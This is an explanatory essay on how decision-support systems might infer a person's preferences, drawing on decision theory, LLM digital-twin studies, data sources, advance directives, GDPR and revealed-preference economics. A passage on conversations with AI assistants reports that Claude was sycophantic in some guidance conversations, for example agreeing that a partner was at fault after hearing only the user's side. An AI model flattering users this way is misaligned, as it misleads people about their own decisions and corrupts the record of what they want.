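# Predicting an individual's preferences for personal advice and decision support

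## What does an adviser need to know about a person's preferences?

A decision-support system is software that helps a person choose by laying out options, predicting outcomes or recommending an option. Many are built for company managers or doctors, and a common design ranks options against several criteria. Advising a person about their own life, such as whether to have an operation or move abroad, is harder because the best option depends on what that person wants. For once-in-a-lifetime decisions, there may be little evidence of what that is. Economists, philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have all worked on inferring people's preferences from their past choices, their answers to questions, what they have written and the records of other people. These fields sometimes use the same words to mean different things, so the definitions matter.

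### Wants and expectations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y". So "this patient prefers surgery to tablets" is a claim about the patient, not about which treatment is better. Many preferences come from a smaller number of values, which are general things a person cares about, such as independence or longevity. Two people with the same values can still rank options differently if their trade-off weights differ, meaning the rates at which they would give up one value for another. For example, one may be willing to give up more years of life than the other to stay independent.

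A person's choices depend on their beliefs about what is true or likely as well as on their preferences, so a choice alone is ambiguous evidence of what they prefer. Someone who picks one sweet over another probably just likes it better, but someone who picks a university course is acting on both a prediction of where it will lead and a judgement of how good that would be. An observer who sees only the choice can't separate the two.

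*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes American workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's stock, even though a single company can fail. These workers may want safety and be wrong about where to find it, since workers in surveys rated their employer's stock, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. A system that inferred from their accounts that they like risk would recommend more of the same mistake. Low saving is also ambiguous. A household that saves little may care little about its later years, or it may care a great deal and underestimate its future medical bills. An adviser needs more than the savings rate to tell which is true, so that it can correct a mistaken belief without trying to change what the household wants.

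Economists distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from what a person chose, from stated preferences, inferred from what a person says in a survey, an interview or a hypothetical choice. They have traditionally distrusted stated preferences because people lose nothing by misreporting what they want. Beshears and colleagues agree that nobody should take such statements at face value, but they think it would be strange to work out what people want without considering their own views. In figures they cite, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year and then started again. An adviser who saw only these smokers' purchases would conclude that they want cigarettes and would miss that most of them also say they want to quit.

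### From rankings to numbers

Utility is a number given to each outcome so that a preferred option has the higher expected number. Economists once meant by it a quantity of pleasure. In current use it usually represents preference and nothing more. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, given the option, and adds up the results:

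EU(option) = Σ P(outcome given option) × U(outcome)

To compare options by expected utility, an adviser needs to know how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others, as well as how they rank them. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker facing a 60% chance of rain. The walker would most like to be dry with free hands, then dry and carrying an umbrella, then wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The ranking and the forecast are the same in both cases, but the advice changes because the middle outcome is halfway between the worst and the best in the first case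 and only a third of the way up in the second.

Gambles can show where an option falls between a person's worst and best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Suppose the traveller finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75. Medical researchers use the same method, called the standard gamble, to put numbers on states of health. The scale runs from this traveller's own worst option to their own best. Another traveller with the same 0.75 might find all three cities delightful or all three dreary, so the numbers can't be used to compare how much two people would enjoy a trip.

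### One operation, two patients

An invented medical decision has the same structure. Surgery offers a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of severe permanent disability. Declining means living on with a chronic condition. Give full health a utility of 1, the disability 0 and the chronic condition *u*. Then:

- surgery: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- declining: *u*

Surgery is better for this person exactly when *u* is below 0.9.

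Ines has a condition that wakes her most nights and made her lose a job she loved. Her *u* is 0.6. Tomas has the same condition, but he has arranged his life around it and dreads losing what he has. His *u* is 0.95. They have the same surgeon and the same odds, and they rank the three outcomes in the same order, but Ines should have the operation and Tomas should not. Neither is making a mistake, and learning more medical facts would not make them agree.

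The adviser only needs to know whether a person's *u* is above or below 0.9. For Ines, an estimate that is off by 0.2 does no harm. People near 0.9 are harder to place, but a mistake harms them less. For someone at 0.88, wrongly declining loses 0.02, which is as bad as an extra two-in-a-hundred chance of the disability instead of full health.

Ines's choice also depends on her beliefs about the operation. If she refuses it, that indicates that her *u* is higher than the chance of success she had in mind. If she thinks the operation succeeds only half the time, her threshold is 0.5, and with a *u* of 0.6 she is right, given that belief, to refuse. An observer who applied the 0.9 threshold would wrongly conclude that her *u* is above 0.9 and that the condition hardly troubles her. An adviser that asked what she thought the odds were would learn more than one that only recorded the refusal.

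The calculation assumes that she weighs a 10% risk at exactly 10%. People often do not choose as expected utility theory predicts, so the threshold is a standard for advice but predicts behaviour poorly.

### Three different targets

"Predicting what someone wants" can mean predicting what the person will choose, what they would choose if informed and calm, or what will turn out well for them. A system can predict one of these well and the others badly.

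A person's choices depend partly on haste, habit and what happens if they do nothing. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. A system could forecast enrolment quite well from the company's rule alone, without any information about how much each employee wanted to save.

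The informed and calm choice is close to what the philosopher Richard Arneson called "ideally considered preferences", which are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. For Ines, it is the choice she would make knowing that the operation succeeds nine times in ten. Nobody observes this choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there seems to be no easy way to work it out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Beshears and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the choices of people with experience or real training in the matter at hand. Brief written information is a weak substitute. In one study they cite, a two-page survey explaining an employer's matching contributions did not lead non-participants to join the plan, although the older ones were passing up free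 money. They also list limited personal experience among the signs that a choice may not reflect a person's interests, and people nearly always have limited experience of what a life-altering decision involves. Ines, for example, has lived with her chronic condition but has only been given a description of the disability.

Whether things turn out well depends partly on luck. If a hundred people like Ines take the right advice, about ten will end up disabled. It also depends on what counts as "well", and philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in material conditions, satisfied wishes or states of mind such as happiness. People also choose for the sake of others. A father might decline the operation because nobody else could look after his child during the recovery, in which case he gets what he prefers but is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons like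 these for doubting that preference can be strongly linked to both welfare and choice.

The most sensible target for an adviser is the choice a person would make if well informed. Predicting the choice they would make unaided adds little, and pursuing a good outcome without consulting them is paternalism. Beshears and colleagues offer the doctor as a model, an expert whose advice the patient is free to ignore. Yet most tests of language models as stand-ins for individuals check whether a system reproduces people's questionnaire answers, which is closer to predicting the unaided choice. Some researchers doubt that people have a definite preference before they choose.

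### Two yardsticks for a predictor

Suppose a company reports that its system places patients on the correct side of 0.9 in 80% of cases. Here are five invented patients and two systems that both reach that figure.

| Patient | *u* | Better option | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.50 | surgery | surgery | surgery |
| Ines | 0.60 | surgery | surgery | surgery |
| Kate | 0.75 | surgery | surgery | surgery |
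| Li | 0.88 | surgery | surgery | decline (wrong) |
| Tomas | 0.95 | decline | surgery (wrong) | decline |
| Correct | | | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

System A is a pooled model, one fitted to many people's data that gives everyone the same prediction. It recommends surgery to everyone because most patients of this kind are better off with it, but it has no information about any one of them and will be wrong about every patient like Tomas. Randomly reassigning each system's five predictions among the patients shows the difference. System A still scores 80%, while System B drops to 56% on average because its predictions were specific to particular patients. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* about digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. They note that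 randomly reassigning a set of simulated answers leaves the group's averages unchanged but removes all information about who gave which answer.

A predictor for individuals should therefore beat a pooled model. For answers on a numerical scale, the usual pooled prediction is the item mean, the average answer that people give to that question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split each answer into the item mean and the person's deviation from it. Where deviations are small, the item mean scores well. They reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported the item mean as a baseline. Random guessing can also score fairly well. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins given a full record of each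 person reached an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.629 for a random benchmark.

The other yardstick is the person's own test-retest consistency, meaning how often, or how closely, they repeat an earlier answer when asked the same question again. It would be unreasonable to expect a system to match answers that people do not repeat themselves. Still, this consistency is a reference point more than a strict ceiling, because a predictor can exceed it. If someone gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten, independently each time, they will agree with an earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A predictor that knew their usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

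Two studies of real people show why a predictor needs both comparisons. Ahn and colleagues rescored the published predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them. In the revised version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used each person's interview and survey answers to predict their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll.

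| Study and model | Pooled prediction | Language model | Same people, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.6 | 72.7 | 81.6 |
| Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 |

The studies used different questions and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Claude Opus 5.5 covered about two-thirds of the distance between the pooled prediction, here the sample's most common answer, and people's own consistency, while GPT-4.1-mini did worse than a prediction that ignores the person. Their scores as a share of retest consistency alone were similar, at 92% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 89% for GPT-4.1-mini. Using a newer model does not by itself explain Claude Opus 5.5's success, because the same model scored 60.4%, barely above the pooled prediction, when given only demographic facts about each person.

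A model that predicts less accurately than the item mean may still have some information about individuals. On another dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's predictions accounted for 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations from the average, and for almost none of it once they reassigned the predictions to other participants. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Misjudging how people in general will answer can reduce a model's accuracy by more than this small amount of information about individuals improves it.

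Both tests use the answers people give, whether or not those answers are sound. A worker who mistakenly thinks the employer's stock is safe may well say so again two weeks later, so a system could pass both tests by predicting the worker's mistake.

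## Which records of a person's preferences exist, and which are missing?

Park and colleagues interviewed each participant for about two hours before a language model predicted their answers. Hardly anyone outside such a study has given an interview like that, so if Ines asks a decision-support system about her operation, it has to start from records that shops, websites and hospitals made for other purposes.

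### Everyday records

| Record | What it contains | Who usually holds it | Decisions it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and ratings | What someone bought, at what price, and how they scored it | Shops, banks, streaming services | The next film, phone or holiday; saving |
| Clicks and viewing time | Pages, videos, searches, often location | Websites, app makers, advertising firms | What to read, watch or buy |
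| Messages and posts | Plans, opinions and complaints in the person's own words | Social media and messaging companies, the person, the people they wrote to | Jobs, moves, relationships |
| Health records | Diagnoses, and treatments accepted or refused | Hospitals, doctors, insurers | Later treatment |
| Surveys | Answers to fixed questions | Pollsters, researchers, employers | Whatever the questions covered |
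| Conversations with AI assistants | Questions, circumstances, reasons, and any notes the assistant keeps | AI companies | Almost anything the person raised |
| Formal statements | Wishes about treatment, property or burial | The person, relatives, lawyers, hospitals | Care once the person can't decide |

Purchase records are most useful for predicting what a person would prefer in similar decisions. Someone's supermarket receipts could help an adviser plan their meals, but would be little help with a decision about surgery. A rating shows whether the person liked what they bought, which a receipt can't, because people often pay for films they end up disliking.

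Clicks are more plentiful and harder to interpret. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014) describes how firms built profiles from what people read, watched and searched for, added location data from their phones, and auctioned the information almost in real time. In one example, a firm profiles a frequent visitor to websites about cars and soccer as a male sports enthusiast, and shows him football tickets when he books a flight to Amsterdam. Such a guess is good enough for an advert, where a mistake does very little harm, but it is a poor basis for medical advice. Ines might spend an evening reading about surgical complications whether she is leaning towards the operation or against it.

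Messages and posts often include reasons, but people write them for an audience. Someone may tell their mother that a job is fine and tell a friend that it is unbearable. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite evidence that algorithms can predict a person's personality traits better than their spouse can, even from Facebook "likes" alone. But a personality trait is not enough to tell which treatment a person would prefer. If an algorithm correctly classed Ines as cautious, an adviser would not know whether she was more cautious about the surgery or about years of broken sleep.

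Health records come closer to showing a person's preferences, since they include earlier treatment decisions. Refolo and colleagues describe a proposed predictor that would learn from a patient's past healthcare decisions. But a patient may have accepted a drug mainly because the doctor recommended it, or refused one because of its price. Researchers can ask about wishes directly in surveys, but few people have answered one about the decision they now face. They also usually remove names before sharing the answers, so an adviser couldn't find Ines's.

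### Conversations with AI assistants

People who consult an AI assistant often describe a decision before they make it, including the options they are considering and what worries them about each, which a receipt doesn't record. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of 1 million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests for guidance, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. People asked whether to take a job or move halfway across the world, and some asked about immigration routes or doses of medication. Some said they used AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

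The 6% is a share of conversations. The share of users who have ever asked Claude for personal guidance is probably much higher, since a regular user might have many conversations about code or email and one about a divorce. Claude's users are also not typical of the population, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that classified the conversations, may have made mistakes.

Some assistants also have a memory, meaning notes or past conversations they can draw on later. This record grows each time the person asks for advice, but it can go out of date. A note that someone wants to move to Lisbon may remain after they have dropped the idea. The transcripts also usually stop before the decision, so Anthropic could not tell from them what people went on to do.

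The assistant also influences the record. Anthropic found sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with or praise of the user, in 9% of the guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. If the user then wrote that they wanted to leave their partner, a later adviser that treated this as a settled wish would partly be relying on what Claude had told the user. Sycophancy may be declining. In tests that continued conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The study predates Anthropic's current models.

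### Advance directives

People make most of these records without thinking of a future adviser. An advance directive is an exception, because a person prepares it in case they become unable to make medical decisions. It takes two main forms. A living will states which treatments the person would want, and a health care power of attorney names a surrogate to decide for them.

In Pew Research Center's *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*, a survey of 8,750 American adults in September 2025, 31% said they had a living will or advance directive. The share rises steeply with age:

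| Age | Have a living will or advance directive |
|---|---|
| Under 60 | About a third or fewer |
| 60s | 44% |
| 70s | 64% |
| 80 and over | About 80% |

*Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017), a review of 150 studies from 2011 to 2016 covering 795,909 people, gives an older, often-quoted estimate of 37%. That figure includes people who had only named a surrogate, which doesn't require stating any treatment preference. According to HealthExec's *Two-thirds of patients haven't completed advance directives for end-of-life care*, the same review found that 29.3% had a living will. Since the review and the survey counted different things, the lower recent figure is not good evidence of a decline. Directives were only somewhat more common among people with chronic conditions (38.2%) than among healthy adults (32.7%).

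Many people also tell their families what they want. Pew Research Center found that 66% of parents aged 65 and over said they had shared their wishes for medical care with their adult children, but only 50% of adults under 65 with a parent in that age group said a parent had done so. The gap could arise because the two groups came from different families, or because a parent may tell one child and not another. Some people may also have forgotten the conversation, or some parents may have thought they had been clear when their children did not think so.

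A directive is only useful if doctors can find it and it covers the decision they face. *Advance Directives Work* (2026), a blog post, reports that most directives are not available when an incapacitated patient reaches hospital. Refolo and colleagues add that available directives often don't address the patient's specific circumstances, though they give no rate. For example, a woman who wrote that she did not want "to be kept alive by machines" may have been picturing years in a coma, but her doctors may need to know whether she would accept three days on a ventilator for a treatable pneumonia.

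The best recent evidence concerns the care that people with directives receive. *Advance Directives Work* compared patients aged 65 and over whose electronic health record contained a directive at least six months before death with those whose record did not. Of the patients with a recorded directive, 19.9% received potentially burdensome care in their last six months and 23.2% died in hospital, compared with 26.8% and 32.1% of those without one. The directives may have caused some of this difference, but people who write one may already want less treatment or be better at getting what they want. They also tend to be richer. Pew Research Center found that 78% of people aged 70 and over with upper incomes had a directive, compared with 59% of those with lower incomes.

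### Why rare decisions leave so little

A streaming service choosing a film for a customer who has rated 300 may have 25 ratings of similar films to use. If the customer's scores for such films typically vary by one star around their average, the uncertainty in an average of *n* ratings is about 1/√*n* stars, which is one star after one film and 0.2 stars after 25. The service also finds out the same evening whether the customer liked its suggestion, and a bad one wastes two hours of the customer's time.

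People decide whether to have a first child once, or never consciously decide at all, and much the same is true of emigrating or stopping treatment. When someone needs advice on one of these decisions, there is therefore no record of them making it before. Their earlier decisions may be somewhat similar, but usually in the less important respects. For example, someone thinking of emigrating may once have moved away for university, but they could easily go home.

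A decision such as emigrating also leaves no record of how the rejected option would have turned out. Someone who disliked a thriller can watch a comedy the next day and compare the two, but someone who moved to Canada ten years ago can only guess how they would have felt had they stayed. If they say they are glad they moved, an adviser learns about only one of the two lives it would need to compare.

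Records of big decisions also tend to omit which options the person had. By contrast, subscribers to a streaming service in the same country choose from much the same catalogue. A man who has no children at 50 may never have wanted any, or he may not have found a partner or been able to afford a family. Someone who stayed in their home country may have applied for a visa and been refused. An adviser that treated all these outcomes as choices would sometimes mistake a lack of options for a preference.

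An adviser could look instead at other people who faced the decision, but they differ from people who didn't, and those who chose one option differ from those who chose the other. The five invented patients from the earlier table show this. Suppose all five are well informed, so Omar, Ines, Kate and Li choose surgery and Tomas declines. On the scale from severe disability (0) to full health (1), the four who have surgery rate life with the chronic condition at 0.68 on average. An adviser that learned only from surgical patients would expect Tomas to give a similar rating and would recommend the operation. Tomas actually rates it at 0.95, but his rating isn't in the data because he didn't have surgery.

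Most of the available evidence for these decisions is therefore indirect. An adviser might find signs in Ines's messages of how much she values independence, but it would have to infer what that implies for a decision about surgery.

### What EU law allows an adviser to collect and infer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling to include automated processing that predicts someone's "personal preferences", so an estimate of how Ines feels about surgery is itself personal data about her. A firm needs a legal ground for making that estimate, such as her consent or a contract with her. It may not use "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An adviser that Ines has chosen can therefore ask to read her medical records. However,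 her consent does not cover information about her sister, whose illness may come up throughout Ines's messages.

Sensitive facts can fall under the stricter rules even when a firm has only inferred them. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example of a political opinion inferred from browsing history. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, notes that shopping habits might indicate a pregnancy before the woman knows. It also describes a courier company that infers a health condition after noticing that an employee's phone is regularly at a clinic at lunchtime. Many useful predictions about life-altering decisions involve inferring sensitive facts. For example, predicting that a patient would refuse a blood transfusion may amount to guessing their religion.

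In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, a leaked draft would have kept the special protection only for data that "directly revealed" a sensitive fact. The Commission dropped that clause before publication. Skadden's *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (2025) notes that the published proposal did not change the EU Court of Justice's broad interpretation of sensitive data.

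The GDPR also gives Ines ways to obtain records that others hold. Under the right of access, she can ask a company for a copy of her personal data, including conclusions it has drawn about her. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. The right to data portability is narrower, covering only data that she provided and that the company processes automatically under her consent or a contract. She can obtain this data in a machine-readable form or, where technically feasible, have it sent directly to another firm. Regulators count her viewing history on a streaming service as data she provided, but not the profile the service built from it.

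The Commission's proposal would restrict access requests. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that people could use the right only for data protection purposes. Getting better advice about an operation might not qualify. National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, softened this in a June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026). Under that draft, a company could treat a request as excessive if it showed that the person making it had an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw the request in return for some benefit. Ines's request would not count as excessive under that test.

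Another rule, in the GDPR, generally prohibits organisations from making decisions based solely on automated processing, such as a software prediction, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include explicit consent. Advice that Ines is free to ignore probably falls outside this rule, because she makes the decision. The rule would probably apply if a hospital withdrew treatment, without any human judgement, because software predicted that the patient would want it to. The campaign network EDRi (2026) explains that the Commission proposed to loosen the rule for contracts by allowing automated decisions even where a human could make the same decision.

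These amendments to the GDPR are not yet law. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, after which the two can negotiate. The Council's position would let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent if they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. The June draft has a narrower exception for sensitive data that ends up in training data by accident. It explicitly excludes data that people give to an AI system while using it, so a company could not rely on the exception to use what Ines tells an assistant about her health.

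## What can a person's past choices reveal?

Ines has the right under EU law to get a supermarket's or streaming service's record of her choices. Since the 1930s, economists have studied what such choices can reveal about the person who made them. Their approach, called revealed-preference theory, starts from the idea that someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another probably likes the one they bought at least as much.

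### When choices contradict each other

Write x₁ for the quantities a person buys on one occasion, p₁ for the prices that day, and p₁·x₁ for the total cost. Economists call x₁ "directly revealed preferred" to another basket x₂ if x₂ would have cost no more:

p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁

If x₂ would have cost less than what the person chose, they strictly prefer their choice, because they could have bought x₂ and had money left for a little more of everything.

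Paul Samuelson's weak axiom, from 1938, forbids two different baskets from each being directly revealed preferred to the other:

if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁ and x₁ ≠ x₂, then p₂·x₁ > p₂·x₂

In words, someone who once passed over x₂ for x₁ should buy x₂ only when x₁ is too expensive. The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so it can miss a circle in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, explain that Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 dealt with such circles, and that Hal Varian's generalised axiom of 1982 also allowed for people who are indifferent between some baskets. Call xᵢ "revealed preferred" to xⱼ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other. The generalised axiom is then:

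if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then pⱼ·xⱼ ≤ pⱼ·xᵢ

If a chain of a person's purchases ranks xᵢ at least as high as xⱼ, the person should never have bought xⱼ when xᵢ was strictly cheaper.

Suppose a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears in a week when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 (apples 1, pears 2) | Cost in week 2 (apples 2, pears 1) |
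|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Each week the shopper paid 10 for one basket when the other would have cost 8. If the shopper always prefers more fruit, the first purchase implies a strict preference for the pear-heavy basket and the second implies the opposite, so no fixed ranking can explain both.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved what a record without such contradictions guarantees. As Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the theorem, purchases satisfy the generalised axiom exactly when there is a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

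Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

These are Afriat's inequalities. Uᵢ is the utility of basket *i*, and λⱼ is roughly the utility of a little more money on occasion *j*. Basket *i* can therefore be better than basket *j* by at most the value of the extra money it would have cost, and if it would have cost less, it must be worse. For the shopper, the inequalities are:

- U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁
- U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

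When the inequalities have a solution, the theorem guarantees that some well-behaved utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else the person could have afforded. Usually many different functions do. The person may not have had any of them in mind, since someone who always spent half the budget on each fruit out of habit would pass the same test.

### How consistent people are

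Most people contradict themselves at least once if they make enough choices, so researchers measure how serious the contradictions are. To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, they shrink every budget by the same factor when working out what a person could have afforded, and find the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. If the shopper's budget of 10 counts as only 8, the rejected basket is no longer strictly cheaper, so the index is 0.8. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret the gap between the index and 1 as the most that a person left "on the table" through inconsistent choices, in this case 20% of the budget. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the index as the most common measure of its kind. However, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 despite a contradiction if one of the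 comparisons is between baskets of exactly equal cost.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) compared the consistency of people's choices with their wealth. In the study, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. The price of a point in each account changed from one choice to the next. Consistency scores averaged 0.881 out of 1, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions between choices. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education.

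A high score does not show that someone chose well. A participant who always put every point in the first account would score a perfect 1, although this often meant paying more for the same chance of a payout. To catch this mistake, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts swapped places, and the average score fell to 0.733.

Dembo and colleagues studied 154 people who divided money among three accounts, two of which had unknown chances of paying out. Only 20 made choices that fit some utility function perfectly, and nobody's choices perfectly fit expected utility, the standard an adviser would apply to Ines's operation. The participants' choices were about as consistent as those in a similar experiment where people knew all the odds. This is mildly encouraging, because people making big decisions rarely know the exact odds.

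An adviser who knows how consistently someone shops may still not know how far to trust their other choices. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how consistently 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China made 22 experimental choices between risky accounts with how consistently they bought meat and vegetables over two years. The average consistency index was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but a person's score in one was uncorrelated with their score in the other.

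Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending shares among their own budgets 10,000 times, to see whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. By this test, about 77% of people approximately maximised some utility function in the experiment, but only 23% did so in the supermarket. The test is hard to pass for anyone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month, because shuffling their choices changes little. People's needs also change over two years. Someone who buys meat for a winter stew and vegetables for a summer salad may seem inconsistent when only the weather has changed. The researchers found that the season and discounts affected consistency in the supermarket.

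### What a consistent record can predict

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast new choices without assuming a particular formula for utility. The forecaster adds a possible new purchase to the person's record of past purchases and checks whether the record still satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The prediction is the set of all purchases that pass this test.

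Imagine a second shopper who bought 4 apples and 3 pears when apples cost 1 and pears 2, then 3 apples and 4 pears when the prices swapped. Each basket cost 10 and the other would have cost 11, so there is no contradiction. Now both fruits cost 1 and the shopper has 7 to spend, on *a* apples and 7 − *a* pears. Both old baskets would cost exactly 7, so the new one must be at least as good as either. That means it can't have been strictly cheaper than the basket the shopper bought on either earlier occasion:

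- at the first prices, *a* + 2(7 − *a*) ≥ 10, so *a* ≤ 4
- at the second prices, 2*a* + (7 − *a*) ≥ 10, so *a* ≥ 3

Two purchases have narrowed the forecast from between 0 and 7 apples to between 3 and 4. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) derived the tightest possible bounds of this kind by also estimating how people's spending patterns change with income. Crawford and De Rock call the improvement dramatic.

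The bounds are this tight only because the new budget is close to the old ones. If the shopper has 20 to spend instead of 7, the conditions become 40 − *a* ≥ 10 and 20 + *a* ≥ 10. Every number of apples from 0 to 20 meets both conditions, so the same two purchases no longer help predict what the shopper will buy.

A first-time decision has the same problem. If Ines chooses surgery, she reveals that she prefers it to declining. That would contradict her record only if a chain of earlier choices ranked declining above surgery, and none does, because she has never faced either option before. Declining would not contradict her record either, so the theory cannot predict which she will choose.

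Adding more kinds of purchases to the record does not fix this. Crawford and Tian calculated the share of all possible spending patterns that would satisfy the generalised axiom. In their example with two purchases, the share was about 82% with two goods and 95% with three. If the number of purchases is fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as goods are added. A record with few choices in each of many areas of someone's life will therefore look consistent almost regardless of what the person wants.

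To infer Ines's preferences about surgery from her other choices, an adviser has to assume that those choices and the surgery decision have something in common, such as risk or lost time, and that she weighs it similarly in each. Statistical choice models rely on assumptions of this kind.

### The same behaviour, different wants

The theory so far assumes that people understand their options and choose what they want. Without that assumption, even perfectly consistent choices are ambiguous evidence of what a person wants. Workers could consistently buy their employer's stock at every price because they mistake it for a safe investment, or because their retirement plan offers nothing else.

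Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching people can solve this problem alone. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores how good each action is for that person in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns R into actions, with whatever biases and errors the person has. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π. They generously assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in every possible situation. A reward function and planner fit the behaviour if *p*(R) = π.

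Take a smoker who buys a packet every morning and tells friends that they want to quit. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any set of wants fits the smoker's behaviour, because the observer can always pair it with a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants.
2. The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
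3. Some absurd explanations are very short. The smoker may want nothing and act by reflex. They may want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. Or they may want the opposite of everything they do and always choose the worst option.
4. Every explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The absurd ones contain almost nothing else, so no rival can be much shorter.
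5. A sensible explanation, such as that the smoker values their health but gives in to cravings, is probably longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
6. Even the sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. If the observer reverses all the wants and also reverses the planner, the behaviour stays the same.

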